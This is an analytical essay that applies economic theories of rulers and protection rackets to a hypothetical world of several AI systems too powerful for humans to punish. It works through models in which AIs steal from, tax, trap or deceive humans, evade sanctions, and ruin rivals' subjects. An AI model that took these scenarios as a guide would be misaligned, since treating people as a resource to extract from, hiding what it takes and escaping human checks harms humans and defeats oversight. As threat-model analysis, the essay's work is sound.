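# Competing rulers, protection rackets and restraint in a world of several powerful AIs

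## Background: rulers as sellers of protection, and a world of several AIs

If several AI systems were each too strong for humans to punish, their rivalry could protect humans from them or add to the harm. Nobody has observed such a world, so arguments about it borrow from older work in economics and history that treats rulers as self-interested sellers of protection. A ruler here is whoever controls enough force in an area to take from the people there, who are its subjects. It could be a king, a warlord, a gang or, in the imagined case, an AI. Its take is what it collects from its subjects in a period, whether as tax, tribute or extortion. The theories explain why rulers who feared no punishment from their subjects have often let them live, work and keep part of what they made. However, most of these theories deal with one ruler at a time.

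### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known account in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He started with China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country, taxed it heavily and pocketed much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to put down bandits and defeated the sizeable force of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Olson asked why most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to roving bandits, who robbed them and left, when Feng robbed them continuously.

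Olson's answer is that a thief shows restraint when he can gain from what he leaves behind. A roving bandit moves on, so anything he spares goes to the next robber. People who expect to be robbed this way have little reason to plant or save, and soon there is not much to steal. A stationary bandit stays in one place, collects regularly and keeps other thieves out. He does better by taking only a part, because people who can count on keeping the rest will produce more for him to tax. He also gains by forbidding murder and maiming, since the victims would be people he taxes, and by paying for public works that raise taxable income enough to cover their cost.

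Olson called this stake in the subjects' output an encompassing interest. The larger the share of any extra output that reaches the ruler, the more he loses by ruining the people who produce it. Olson therefore disliked the phrase "predatory state". He compared such a ruler to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. But ranchers raise cattle for slaughter, so the comparison is less comforting than Olson made it sound.

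Olson observed that hunting and gathering peoples had little reason to keep slaves or subjugate other tribes, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. Stationary banditry needs a tax base, meaning output or property that a ruler can collect from. Under this theory, a ruler has no reason to look after subjects who yield less than it takes to hold them.

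### How much a selfish ruler takes

Even a purely greedy ruler can have reason not to take everything. Suppose that subjects would produce 100 units a year if untaxed, and that taxes discourage production in proportion to the tax rate *t*, so that output is 100(1 − *t*). The ruler collects the rate times the output, or 100*t*(1 − *t*).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's take | Left to subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
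| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The take peaks at 25, when *t* is one half. Beyond that point, a higher rate shrinks output so much that the ruler collects less, so a ruler who cares only about revenue will stop there. Olson thought real autocrats had often raised their rates to the peak, citing the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the later Roman Empire.

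Subjects still do poorly at the peak. They keep 25 of the 100 units they could have had, the ruler takes another 25, and the remaining 50 are never produced. The peak is at one half because output is assumed to fall in a straight line as the rate rises. The ruler's restraint depends on how much subjects cut back their work when he takes more. If they go on working almost regardless of the rate, because they are desperate or under guard, the peak moves up. With output of 100(1 − *t*)^¼, for instance, the ruler's best rate is 80%, at which he takes about 53 units and leaves his subjects about 13.

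The ruler's share of output also affects how much he spends on public works. If he takes half, he receives half of any increase in output, so he keeps spending on roads or flood defences only while the last unit spent adds at least two units of output. Olson used a share of one third, at which the last unit must add at least three. The ruler therefore doesn't build projects that would repay their cost to the population but not to him.

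All of this assumes that the ruler expects to still be in power next year. Once the 50 units are in the barn, he could seize all of them. He would gain an extra 25 now, but his subjects would see little point in working in later years. Olson accepted that an autocrat with no reason to care about future output has the incentives of a roving bandit and becomes one.

Actual rulers may not be this calculating. In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Tyler Cowen doubted that stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao maximise profit. Olson had already answered part of this objection. He wrote that the social costs of autocrats come mostly from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains, and that Stalin extracted a larger share of output for the regime's purposes than any other kind of regime had managed. This explains how rulers use their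 revenue, but it doesn't cover a ruler who will sacrifice revenue for some other end, and the example above puts no limit on what such a ruler might do. *State-Building in Historical Perspective* (2010), by the political scientist Carles Boix, reviewed models of this kind and found that scholars had done little to test them.

### Rulers as racketeers

Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, likened the rulers of early modern Europe to racketeers, who charge people for protection from dangers the racketeers themselves help create. These rulers built their states through war, because they had to set up tax offices, courts and police to get money and supplies for their armies. Their need for revenue also gave subjects some leverage, and where ordinary people resisted hard enough, rulers conceded protection and limits on their own power.

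Tilly, a historical sociologist, drew this analogy from a few centuries of European experience. He thought it worth taking seriously, but admitted that his essay contained few illustrations and no real evidence. His account is useful alongside Olson's because it includes competition between neighbouring rulers, who tax their subjects to fund wars meant to check or overcome their rivals.

Tilly took the idea of protection as a business from Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice. Lane described governments as selling protection whether people want it or not, and argued that, unlike in most trades, competition generally raises the cost of providing it. In Lane's scheme, a prince who spends 50 on armed force and collects 75 in taxes keeps 25 as tribute. If a stronger neighbour forces him to spend 70, he keeps 5, and his subjects pay as much as before.

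### What a world of several AIs would be

Much of the early writing about very capable AI assumed that one system would end up in control. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. The opposite case is a multipolar scenario. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference page on the AI debate forum LessWrong, defines it as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world.

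That definition also covers a future in which humans keep every AI under control, so the question about rulers needs narrower terms. An AI power is an AI system, or many copies acting as one, that humans cannot punish or overrule. A multipolar AI world contains several AI powers, none of which can subdue all the others at once.

The number of rulers in such a world depends on who decides and who collects, not on the number of machines. A single model acting on its own account would be one ruler. So would ten thousand copies of a model that pursued the same ends and pooled what they took, but if the copies split into camps that competed for the same humans, each camp would be a separate ruler. A company or state run through AI would also count, provided that no human inside or outside it could still overrule the AI. If its directors or ministers could still switch the system off, the ruler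 would be human and the AI would be a powerful tool.

The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems from a world of almost countless AIs. Theories of rulers fit the oligopoly better, since a stationary bandit has to be large enough to hold a domain. Many AIs with weak, overlapping claims on the same people would be closer to Olson's roving bandits.

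No AI rules anyone in 2026, and the essay calls its subject highly speculative. Evidence from kings and gangs shows how human rulers have responded to certain incentives. That evidence applies to AIs only if they have lasting aims, weigh the future against the present, and want something that humans produce.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several superintelligent AIs would be safer for humans than one. They imagine that each new AI has a one in ten chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a one in ten chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be advocates for humans. Humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They concede that long and fruitless warfare between AIs could make humanity a "civilian casualty".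 *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* also warns that competition would weaken friendly AIs, because those that spend resources on helping humans would lose ground to those that do not.

Both arguments rely on some of the AIs caring about people. The theories of rulers cover a harder case, in which none of the AIs care and any restraint has to come from self-interest.

### Why one ruler's restraint does not settle the case of several

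Olson's stationary bandit limits what he takes from his subjects because he has a monopoly on robbing them. Suppose instead that two AI powers draw on the same human population, neither can keep the other out, and each sets its own rate, *a* and *b*. Output is now 100(1 − *a* − *b*). The first power collects 100*a*(1 − *a* − *b*), which is largest when *a* is half of the share the other leaves, or (1 − *b*)/2. The second power's best rate is likewise (1 − *a*)/2, so the two rates settle at one third each.

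Humans then lose two thirds of what they make. Output falls to about 33, each AI power takes about 11, and humans keep 11 instead of the 25 they would have kept under a single ruler. The AI powers also collect less in total, 22 instead of the 25 a single ruler would have taken. With ten such powers, the combined rate rises to ten elevenths, output drops to 9, and humans keep less than one unit. Each power gets the full benefit of raising its own rate, while the others bear part of the damage. This is a simplified version of what Olson called "uncoordinated competitive theft", and it can happen even if every power plans ahead and none of them fight.

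Rulers can escape the trap by dividing the territory so that each has a monopoly at home, but each then shares borders with rulers who have subjects of their own. Olson did not model this case, and his remarks on it suggest different outcomes. He wrote that if no leader can overpower the rest, each may set up a small autocracy. If the rival groups are too intermingled to be divided into separate domains, their leaders may prefer sharing power to fruitless fighting, which is how he explained England's settlement of 1689. In a footnote, he added that when war makes borders uncertain, an autocrat's stake in any particular piece of land becomes shorter-lived, and in the limit the autocrat behaves like a roving bandit.

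The English example offers humans limited reassurance. The groups that shared power after 1689 did so because each could make trouble for the others, whereas humans facing AI powers could not, by definition, punish them. A balance of power among the AIs might lead to a settlement in which humans are part of what the AIs divide. Boix makes the related point that the models assume one stationary bandit for simplicity, although states generally form when several bandits combine to rule over everyone else.

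Two papers reach opposite conclusions about competition between rulers. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that rival AIs limit how much each takes from humans, because humans robbed too harshly by one AI can move part of their productive capacity to another. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, find that human lords compete with weapons over land and spend on fighting whatever their protection had saved, a loss economists call dissipation.

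Rulers are equally selfish in both accounts, but they compete for different things. Thompson's AIs compete for subjects who can move, and a ruler attracts them by taking less from them or protecting them better. The lords in Konrad and Skaperdas's model compete for territory, fighting over people who have nowhere else to go. Konrad and Skaperdas accept that states today often compete for mobile people, but they doubt that this was the usual form of competition in the past, when serfs could not leave the land and free peasants had few places to take their labour.

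## Competition for people who can leave

The idea that people can restrain a ruler by leaving owes much to a paper about American towns.

### Towns that compete for residents

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, asked how governments could learn how much residents value shared services such as police and parks, in order to supply the right amount. Each resident has reason to understate this, hoping to enjoy the services while others pay for them. Tiebout argued that local governments can avoid this problem because towns offer different combinations of taxes and services. Parents who move to a town with good schools and high taxes show that they are willing to pay for good schools.

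The argument rests on seven assumptions. Residents move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. They live on dividends, so they don't have to stay near a job. One town's services neither help nor harm its neighbours. Each town has a best size, set by something it cannot expand, such as a beach. Towns below that size try to attract newcomers, towns at that size try to keep their numbers steady, and towns above it try to shed people. Tiebout accepted that real residents are neither fully informed nor fully mobile, and that the result gets worse as the cost of moving rises.

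Greedy rulers hardly feature in this account. Each town has a roughly fixed pattern of taxes and spending, and people sort themselves among the towns. Tiebout added in a footnote that officials who fail to keep taxes as low as those of similar towns will lose their jobs, but that pressure works only if somebody can dismiss them. Nobody could dismiss an AI power, so competition could restrain it only through its income. Even for ordinary towns, much of the later research reaches different conclusions about efficiency, as a reader's reply on Econlib (2012) points out.

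### An AI that humans can still punish

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a revision of his 2025 paper, Thompson applies similar reasoning to AIs that can rob people. He starts with a benchmark in which humans can still punish the AI. The AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy or steal it.

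If the AI steals, humans can accept the loss or impose sanctions, such as fining the AI, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI does best if it steals unpunished, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and humans punish it. Humans will impose sanctions only if they lose less by doing so than by accepting the theft. Suppose they lose 8 if they accept the theft and 5 if they recover the zinc and punish the AI. They will punish it, and since the AI expects this, it buys the zinc. If they would lose 10 by imposing sanctions, they will accept the theft and the AI will steal.

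So even in this most favorable case, humans tolerate some theft, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources. But a purely selfish AI obeys the law whenever the threat of punishment is believable.

### An AI that humans can only leave

Thompson then supposes that the AI can undo or evade any sanction, and that there are other, equally strong AIs nearby. Each can rob the humans in its own area but not the other AIs. Because each has a monopoly on theft in its area, Thompson avoids the earlier problem of several AIs taking from the same people.

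The game repeats without end. In each period the AI can trade, steal or skim. Skimming means taking less than everything, leaving enough that people choose to stay. Humans see what the AI has done and can then do nothing, attempt sanctions, or flee to a rival, taking part of their capacity to produce zinc with them. Sanctions no longer work, so humans never use them. Instead, they leave for good if the AI ever steals.

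Four quantities decide what the AI does:

- *S* is what it gets in a period when it steals everything.
- *T* is what it gets in a period when it skims.
- *s* is what it gets in each period after people have fled.
- *δ*, the discount factor, is how much the AI values one unit next period compared with one unit now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a more patient AI has a higher *δ*.

Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s*. Trading gives the AI less than any of these, so it never trades once humans can no longer punish it.

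An AI that skims for ever gets *T* now, *T* next period, and so on. Added up with later periods discounted, this comes to *T*/(1 − *δ*). An AI that steals gets *S* once and *s* in every later period, which comes to *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). It will skim if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) and rearranging gives Thompson's condition for restraint:

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

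If *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, an AI that steals gains an extra 4 units today but loses 4 in every later period, because it gets 2 instead of 6. The condition becomes 8*δ* ≥ 4, so the AI skims if *δ* is at least 0.5.

| Discount factor *δ* | Value of skimming for ever | Value of stealing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 | Steals |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | Skims (the two are equal) |
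| 0.8 | 30 | 18 | Skims |

### What rivalry adds in the model

Thompson next considers an AI without effective rivals, which could happen if humans cannot leave, the AIs collude, or one AI is far stronger than the rest. The AI now chooses between trading, stealing and taxing. Its income still falls after a theft, but now for the reason Olson gave: robbed people produce less. Thompson uses the same letters for the AI's payoffs and gets the same inequality.

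He expects a single AI to pass this test because a digital system can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. Some safety researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, hoping they will be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. By the same reasoning, Thompson warns that such an AI would be more likely to steal everything if it became too strong to punish. He also accepts that his reasoning applies to slavery, since a patient owner would feed, treat and educate human slaves to the extent that this raised the output it could take from them.

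The inequality is the same with and without rivals, so rivalry doesn't help humans when the AI is patient. Either way, the AI collects *T* and Thompson assigns humans the same loss, *h*. Rivals help only when the AI is too impatient to hold back. Humans who can leave are then robbed once and lose less afterwards, while trapped humans lose everything they make in every period.

This is hard to reconcile with Thompson's ranking of the cases. He writes that human welfare is highest when humans can impose sanctions, lower under rival AIs, lower still under a single ruler, and lowest with an AI that has only one chance to take anything. To rank rival AIs above a patient single ruler, he would have to show that a skim is smaller than a tax, and the model doesn't show that. The last place is also odd, because an AI with only one chance to take anything still leaves humans with their benchmark payoff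 if it is willing to pay for zinc in advance.

Thompson's main conclusion is that the worst outcome happens only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail at once. If each had an even chance of failing and the three were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in eight. But they are unlikely to be independent, because an AI strong enough to defeat every sanction is probably strong enough to stop people leaving too. If enforcement and exit always failed together, the chance would be one in four. Avoiding the worst outcome also may not mean much, because by Thompson's test an AI that leaves people just enough to keep them working has avoided it.

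Economists have not yet given the model much scrutiny in print. The blog Marginal Revolution posted Thompson's abstract in November 2025 and welcomed the paper as a contribution to a literature that still needs building, but didn't examine the argument. No detailed reply seems to have followed.

### How low rivals would bid

No AI in Thompson's model sets its take to attract people from its neighbours, although he refers to a "market for theft" in which AIs compete by taking less. He assumes the size of the skim, and a larger skim makes the condition easier to meet. If *T* were 8 instead of 6, an AI with a discount factor of 0.25 would hold back, because stealing would gain it so little.

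He also assumes that people who flee will find a gentler ruler. In a footnote he suggests that a rival might take less because it has less use for zinc, is more benevolent, or has a comparative advantage in stealing. Each of these reasons depends on the rival being different from the AI that people are fleeing. If every AI took everything newcomers had, nobody would gain by moving, so the threat to leave would not restrain any of the AIs.

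Ordinary price competition can supply the missing step. The following example is not from Thompson's paper. Suppose each person makes 10 units a year beyond what they need to live on, and protecting a person costs an AI power 2 units a year. Two identical AI powers hold half the people each, and moving is free. If both take 8, either one can cut its take to 7.9 and attract everyone. It then earns 5.9 per person from the whole population instead of 6 per person from half of it. The other has the same reason to undercut, and this continues until both take 2. Below that, each person costs more to protect than they pay. People end up keeping 8 of their 10 units, even though neither AI cares about them.

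The cost of moving weakens this protection. Suppose moving costs a person the equivalent of 3 units a year. A rival still cannot afford to take less than 2, so a ruler can take up to 5 before its subjects would gain by leaving, which leaves each person 5 units instead of 8. If moving costs 8 or more, the ruler can take all 10 and rivals make no difference.

In the example, rivalry has the effect Thompson claims, even among equally greedy AIs. The result depends heavily on how easily people can move, and on several other conditions that Tiebout could more or less take for granted in American suburbs.

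### Getting out with something to offer

People who leave hurt their old ruler only to the extent that they take their output with them. Tiebout avoided this problem by assuming that everyone lives on dividends, which they can receive anywhere. Thompson has people take only part of their zinc capacity with them, and how much they take matters a great deal. In the numerical example, the AI's income falls from 6 to 2 after people flee. If it fell only to 5, because the mines and smelters stayed and kept running, the AI would need a discount factor of at least 0.8 to hold back. A programmer can take most of what makes her productive across a border, while a miner has to leave the mine behind. If human work came to depend on power stations and computers that an AI power controlled, even the programmer might arrive with little to offer.

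An AI power could also close its borders. An AI that defeats every government could probably stop people from leaving, though Thompson's model assumes that it can't. In the price example with moving costs of 3, a ruler could take 10 from a trapped person and only 5 from a mobile one, so it would be worth spending up to 5 units a year per person to keep people in. Human rulers have made this kind of calculation. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because so many of its people were leaving.

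Rivals might help people escape because they can collect payments from each new arrival, but competition also weakens this motive. A rival makes no profit from a newcomer who pays 2 and costs 2 to protect, so it has no reason to risk a confrontation at the border to help that person escape.

### Seeing what a ruler takes

People also have to know what their ruler is taking. Tiebout noted that the costs of neighbouring towns are on public record and easy to compare. In Thompson's game, humans always see whether the AI has stolen or skimmed. He extends the model to pollution, which he treats as taking from people without paying them, but people may not notice pollution for years.

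Suppose we change his example so that people have only a one in ten chance of noticing an AI's theft in each period, and they go on producing until they notice. With the other values unchanged, the AI needs a discount factor of about 0.91 to refrain from stealing, up from 0.5. An AI much more capable than the people it rules might hide its theft even better, or mislead them about conditions elsewhere.

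Even a theft that everyone sees may not drive people away. Thompson shows that they would rather flee than be robbed in every period, but an AI might steal everything once and then go back to skimming. Under his ordering of the payoffs, people lose less by being skimmed at home than by living under the rival, so they would be tempted to stay if they believed the theft was a one-off. An AI that expected them to stay could steal every few years. To follow the rule of leaving for good after a single theft, people must stay away even when returning looks better.

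### Trusting the next ruler

A rival's promise to take less helps people only if the rival keeps it after they arrive. In the price example, a rival attracts people by offering to take 2. Leaving again would cost them 3, so the rival can then raise its take to 5 without losing them. People who foresee this will ignore the offer and expect to pay 5 wherever they go. Their present ruler can then take 8 before they would leave. If they come to expect 8 elsewhere, that ruler can take all 10. By the same reasoning, the take rises to whatever a single ruler would choose even if moving costs much less than 3, so long as it costs something.

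Reputation could stop an AI power's take from rising. A power that wants more people next year has reason to treat this year's arrivals well, if outsiders can see how it treats them. This works best while many people are still free to move and choosing where to go. Once most have settled, an AI power may gain more by raising its take from the people it has than it would lose by attracting fewer new ones.

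A binding promise would solve the problem more directly. In discussing the single ruler, Thompson suggests that an AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. He does not explain who would enforce the limit. Humans cannot, by definition, and rival AIs would have little reason to enforce a promise that helps a competitor attract people.

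### Being worth admitting

Competition lowers what rulers take only if they want more subjects. Some of Tiebout's towns do not, and once a town is full, people who would have liked to live there must settle for their next choice. An AI power might demand much more before admitting someone, because it would also give up other uses of the land and energy that person needs. Suppose those other uses would be worth 4 units a year to the AI, on top of the 2 it spends on protection. The lowest take it can offer is then 6. If they would be worth 9, it would have to take 11 from someone who produces only 10, so it would not admit that person.

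The essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates the limits of comparative advantage with the European arrival in the Americas. Native Americans could have kept trading with Europeans, but their labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds something similar in a model where AIs bid for human partners. Bidding gives humans the full value of their cooperation, but that value falls to zero once AIs stop depending on humans, no matter how many AIs are bidding.

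Thompson's main answer is that even a far more capable AI could gain by leaving some work to humans. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them as a side effect, and suggests people could bribe it to stop. But an AI that wants nothing humans have would be hard to bribe.

### People who cannot move

Some people will be unable to leave even if borders are open. They might be too ill to travel, be caring for someone who is, or work land they cannot take with them. Whether their neighbours' ability to leave also protects them depends on whether the ruler has to treat everyone alike.

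Suppose an AI power in the price example with moving costs of 3 has 100 subjects, 20 of whom are stuck, and must take the same amount from each. If it takes 5, everyone stays and it earns 300 after paying for protection. If it takes all 10, the 80 who can move will leave, and it earns only 160 from the rest. It therefore takes 5, and the 20 stuck subjects benefit from their neighbours' freedom to leave. But if 50 are stuck, taking everything from them earns 400, so the AI would rather do that and let the others leave. Each mobile person who leaves brings those who remain closer to the point where the AI prefers to take everything.

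An AI power that could tell the two groups apart could take 5 from the people able to leave and 10 from the rest. Human tax collectors have trouble telling who is about to emigrate, but an AI power that ran most of the local economy would probably know a good deal about each person's health, family and savings. People who cannot move would then be no better off with several AIs in the world than with one, and would depend on their own ruler's stake in what they produce.

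## Competition by force for people who cannot leave

Konrad and Skaperdas begin with people who cannot move, and compare four ways of protecting them. Peasants can guard their own crops, villages can organise a joint defence, one ruler can hire guards, or several lords can fight over the same population. Nobody in the model can enforce a contract, so people keep only what they can defend. *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas, 2011) works through a simpler version, which is easiest to follow with a population of 100.

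### Peasants, bandits and village militias

Each peasant would produce one unit of output by farming full time. Because of bandits, he spends a share *x* of his time guarding his crops and farms the rest of the time. Guarding lets him keep a share *x* of what he grows, so he ends up with *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is one half. He then produces half a unit, keeps 1/4 and loses 1/4 to bandits.

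Anyone can become a bandit, and people switch between farming and banditry until both provide the same income. This leaves 50 peasants and 50 bandits, each living on 1/4 of a unit. Total output is 25 units, when it could have been 100. The population loses 50 units because bandits grow nothing, and another 25 because peasants spend half their time on guard.

Protection takes less of each person's time when people share it, since one lookout can warn a whole village. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, a village whose members each give a quarter of their time to joint defence is as safe as if each had spent half his time guarding alone. More generally, a share *z* of everyone's time gives as much protection as √*z* spent separately. But each member would rather leave the work to the others. In a village of ten, someone who stands watch for an hour gives up the whole hour and gets a tenth of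 the benefit. Larger groups therefore contribute less per head, and Konrad and Skaperdas expect groups to stay as small as joint defence allows.

Even so, everyone gains. With these formulas, each member would have about 0.30 in a group of five and about 0.27 in a group of ten. Bandits also do better than before, because fewer of them share the loot. Self-government is the best for the population of the arrangements that Konrad and Skaperdas compare.

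### One ruler

A ruler can provide the same cheap protection by hiring guards, but guards who can keep bandits out of a village can also take its crops. Peasants therefore keep guarding what they grow, now from the ruler as well. Olson's autocrat sets a tax rate, and his subjects respond by working less. This ruler instead takes as much as he can by force, and peasants have no reason to believe him if he promises to take less.

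Suppose first that the ruler is exactly as good as bandits at taking from peasants. A peasant still spends half his time on guard and still keeps 1/4. The ruler hires 20 guards, just enough to end banditry, and pays each of them the 1/4 they could earn elsewhere. The other 80 people farm and produce 40 units. Peasants and guards receive 25 of these, the same total that peasants and bandits had under anarchy. The ruler keeps the other 15, which is the entire increase in output.

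An organised force would probably be better at taking than scattered bandits. Konrad and Skaperdas suppose that a peasant who spends a share *x* of his time on guard can protect only a share *x*² of his output from the ruler. He ends up with *x*²(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is two thirds. He then works a third of the time, produces 1/3 and keeps 4/9 of that, or 4/27. This is about 0.15, roughly 40% less than the 0.25 he kept under anarchy, when he had to guard against bandits.

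The ruler hardly gains from this. In Skaperdas's figures he needs only 10 guards, so 90 people farm, but they work so little that output is 30 units instead of 40. After paying his guards he has 15.2 units instead of 15. His subjects lose about 10 units in total, nearly all because they spend more time guarding and less working. A ruler may also need an elite corps to watch the guards and help collect tribute. If this corps made up more than a sixth of the population, output would fall below the 25 units produced under anarchy.

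### What rivals spend to win a prize

A ruler who makes 15 units a year will attract competitors. Economists study this kind of rivalry with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's spending on force into its share of a prize. In the standard proportional version, a side that accounts for 60% of the spending gets 60% of the prize.

Suppose two rivals contest a prize of 100 and split it in proportion to what each spends on arms. If each spends 10, each gets 50 and comes out 40 ahead. If one spends 20 instead, it gets two thirds of the prize and comes out about 47 ahead, which gives the other a reason to spend more too. They stop at 25 each, where spending more would cost either of them more than it gained. Each still gets half the prize, as it would have if neither had armed, but together they have spent 50.

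With *n* equal rivals, total spending is 100(*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Left over for all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 |

Waste grows with the number of rivals because each has a smaller share of the soldiers, and so less reason to stop adding more. Every soldier a side adds makes those already in the field count for less, including its own. A side with half the soldiers bears much of that loss itself, while a side with a tenth gains almost entirely at the expense of others.

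The waste also depends on how much an advantage in force increases a side's share of the prize. Konrad and Skaperdas model this by raising each side's spending to a power *m*, between 0 and 1. The proportional contest has *m* = 1. When *m* = 1/2, a side with four times as many soldiers as its rival gets only twice as much of the prize, and every spending total in the table halves.

### Competing lords

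In the last stage of the model, lords hire warriors as well as guards. The warriors seize peasants from other lords and stop their own lord's peasants from leaving. Each lord's share of the peasants equals his share of all the warriors. The lords compete for what the peasants yield after the guards are paid. If lords are no better than bandits at taking, a population of 100 divides as follows.

| | Producers | Guards | Warriors | Bandits | Output | Each person keeps | Rulers' total profit |
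|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 1/4 | 0 |
| One ruler | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1/4 | 15 |
| Two rulers | 62 | 15 | 23 | 0 | 31 | 1/4 | 6 |
| Ten rulers | 52 | 13 | 35 | 0 | 26 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Free entry | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 25 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the last row, anyone can become a lord, and people keep doing so until lords earn no more than peasants. Each of the 100 people then earns 1/4, so total output is 25, the same as under anarchy, even though the former bandits now work as guards and warriors. Konrad and Skaperdas describe this as a more organised anarchy, made up of predatory states.

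Skaperdas reaches the same end point, with half the people producing, an eighth guarding and three eighths fighting. He calculates that four lords are enough to use up the whole surplus, but his formula for warriors overlooks the guards a lord must hire for each peasant he wins. When lords account for this cost, they fight less hard, and the surplus approaches zero only as the number of lords grows large. A high cost of entry, such as the price of a castle, limits the number of lords and preserves more of the output.

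Each peasant keeps the same amount in every row, so peasants are no worse off under ten lords than under one. Rivalry destroys the 15 units that a single ruler would have kept, which hurts peasants only if he would have spent some of it on things they value, such as roads. Konrad and Skaperdas conclude that more competition leads to worse outcomes because they count the rulers' income as part of the total. Unlike competition for mobile people, which can lower what rulers take, competition by force does not, but in this version of the model it doesn't raise it either.

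### Why free villages do not survive among lords

Self-governing villages gave people the best results, but they would not necessarily displace the lords, because a village surrounded by lords has to hold them off as well as the bandits. With two lords, there are 23 warriors for 62 producers. To match that, a village would have to put about three eighths of its members' time into fighting. Even if they used the rest of their time perfectly, each would end up with about 0.19, less than the 0.25 that a lord's peasant keeps. With more lords, the village would have to spend even more of its time fighting.

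A village cannot solve this by hiring warriors as a lord does. Skaperdas points out that a company that hires out security guards today answers to the courts, but under anarchy nothing would stop the guards from robbing their employers. Humans who wanted to hire one AI power to defend them against another would have the same problem.

Konrad and Skaperdas could find no example in which free villages last, though they accept that other formulas might allow it. Skaperdas suggests two conditions that could help them survive. More productive people can afford a stronger defence, which fits the trading cities of late medieval Italy. Less effective weapons also reduce the resources needed for defence, and he thinks this may have helped the early city-states of Sumer. Neither is likely to help humans among AI powers, which would probably have better weapons and a more productive economy.

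### How rivalry can harm subjects

In the table, the rivalry leaves peasants unharmed only because several of the model's assumptions favour them. One is that lords are no better than bandits at taking output. If peasants can keep only *x*² of their output from a lord, they end up with 4/27 whether there is one lord or many. Once free entry has used up the surplus, total output is then about 15, well below the 25 of anarchy, and nobody, including the lords, has gained from the lords' protection.

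Lords in the model also pay warriors as much as a peasant earns, whereas real rulers have often forced people to fight. If the 23 warriors under two rulers were unpaid and all else stayed the same, average income among ordinary people would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19. It would probably fall further, because lords would want more warriors if they didn't have to pay them.

The model also involves no actual fighting. The lords compare armies and divide the peasants accordingly, so no crops are destroyed. Skaperdas (2002), in *Warlord Competition*, argued that rivals will usually prefer this kind of armed peace because war is destructive and people dislike risk. Rivals may still go to war if they misjudge each other's strength or aims, and people living on the disputed land would then bear much of the damage.

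Rulers can also harm people on purpose to weaken a rival who lives off them. Suppose two lords divide a prize of 100 in proportion to their warriors, and each has 50. If one of them burns farms whose taxes pay for 10 of the other's warriors, he has 50 of the remaining 90, and his share rises to about 56. To gain as much by recruiting, he would have had to hire 12 or 13 more men. He doesn't have to capture the farms, and he loses no revenue by ruining their owners, since they were not paying him.

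English commanders did this in France during the Hundred Years' War. In the autumn of 1355 Edward, Prince of Wales, later known as the Black Prince, led an army from Bordeaux almost to the Mediterranean and back. His men burned towns and farms along the way and made little attempt to hold the country they crossed. That December one of his senior officials, Sir John Wingfield, wrote home that the places they had destroyed used to provide the French king with more money for his war each year than half his kingdom did. Wingfield was boasting, and his figure is doubtful, but the letter shows that the English understood the damage would reduce French revenue.

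Olson's encompassing interest gives a ruler reason to spare his subjects, but it also gives his rivals reason to ruin them. Both reasons grow stronger as the subjects become more productive. If humans supplied much of an AI power's income, a rival that could not capture them might destroy the factories and power lines they worked with. Humans who produced little of value would be safer from such attacks, though their own ruler would have less reason to spare them.

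### When the fighters are machines

War reduces output in Konrad and Skaperdas's model because warriors could otherwise be farming. AI powers would instead fight with machines and software, which need energy, land and computer chips. If machines did all the guarding and fighting in the example, all 100 people could farm. They would produce 50 units, twice as much as under competing lords. But they would still spend half their time protecting their output and would still keep only 1/4 each. The AI powers would take the other 25 units and might use them to fight each other.

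Humans would suffer more if the war used up things they need to live. A powerful AI might have to choose between supplying electricity to a town and supplying it to a weapons factory. The town would bring in income year after year, but if a rival is arming quickly, the AI may need weapons before that income arrives. It could face the same choice over land, since a field that feeds people could also hold solar panels.

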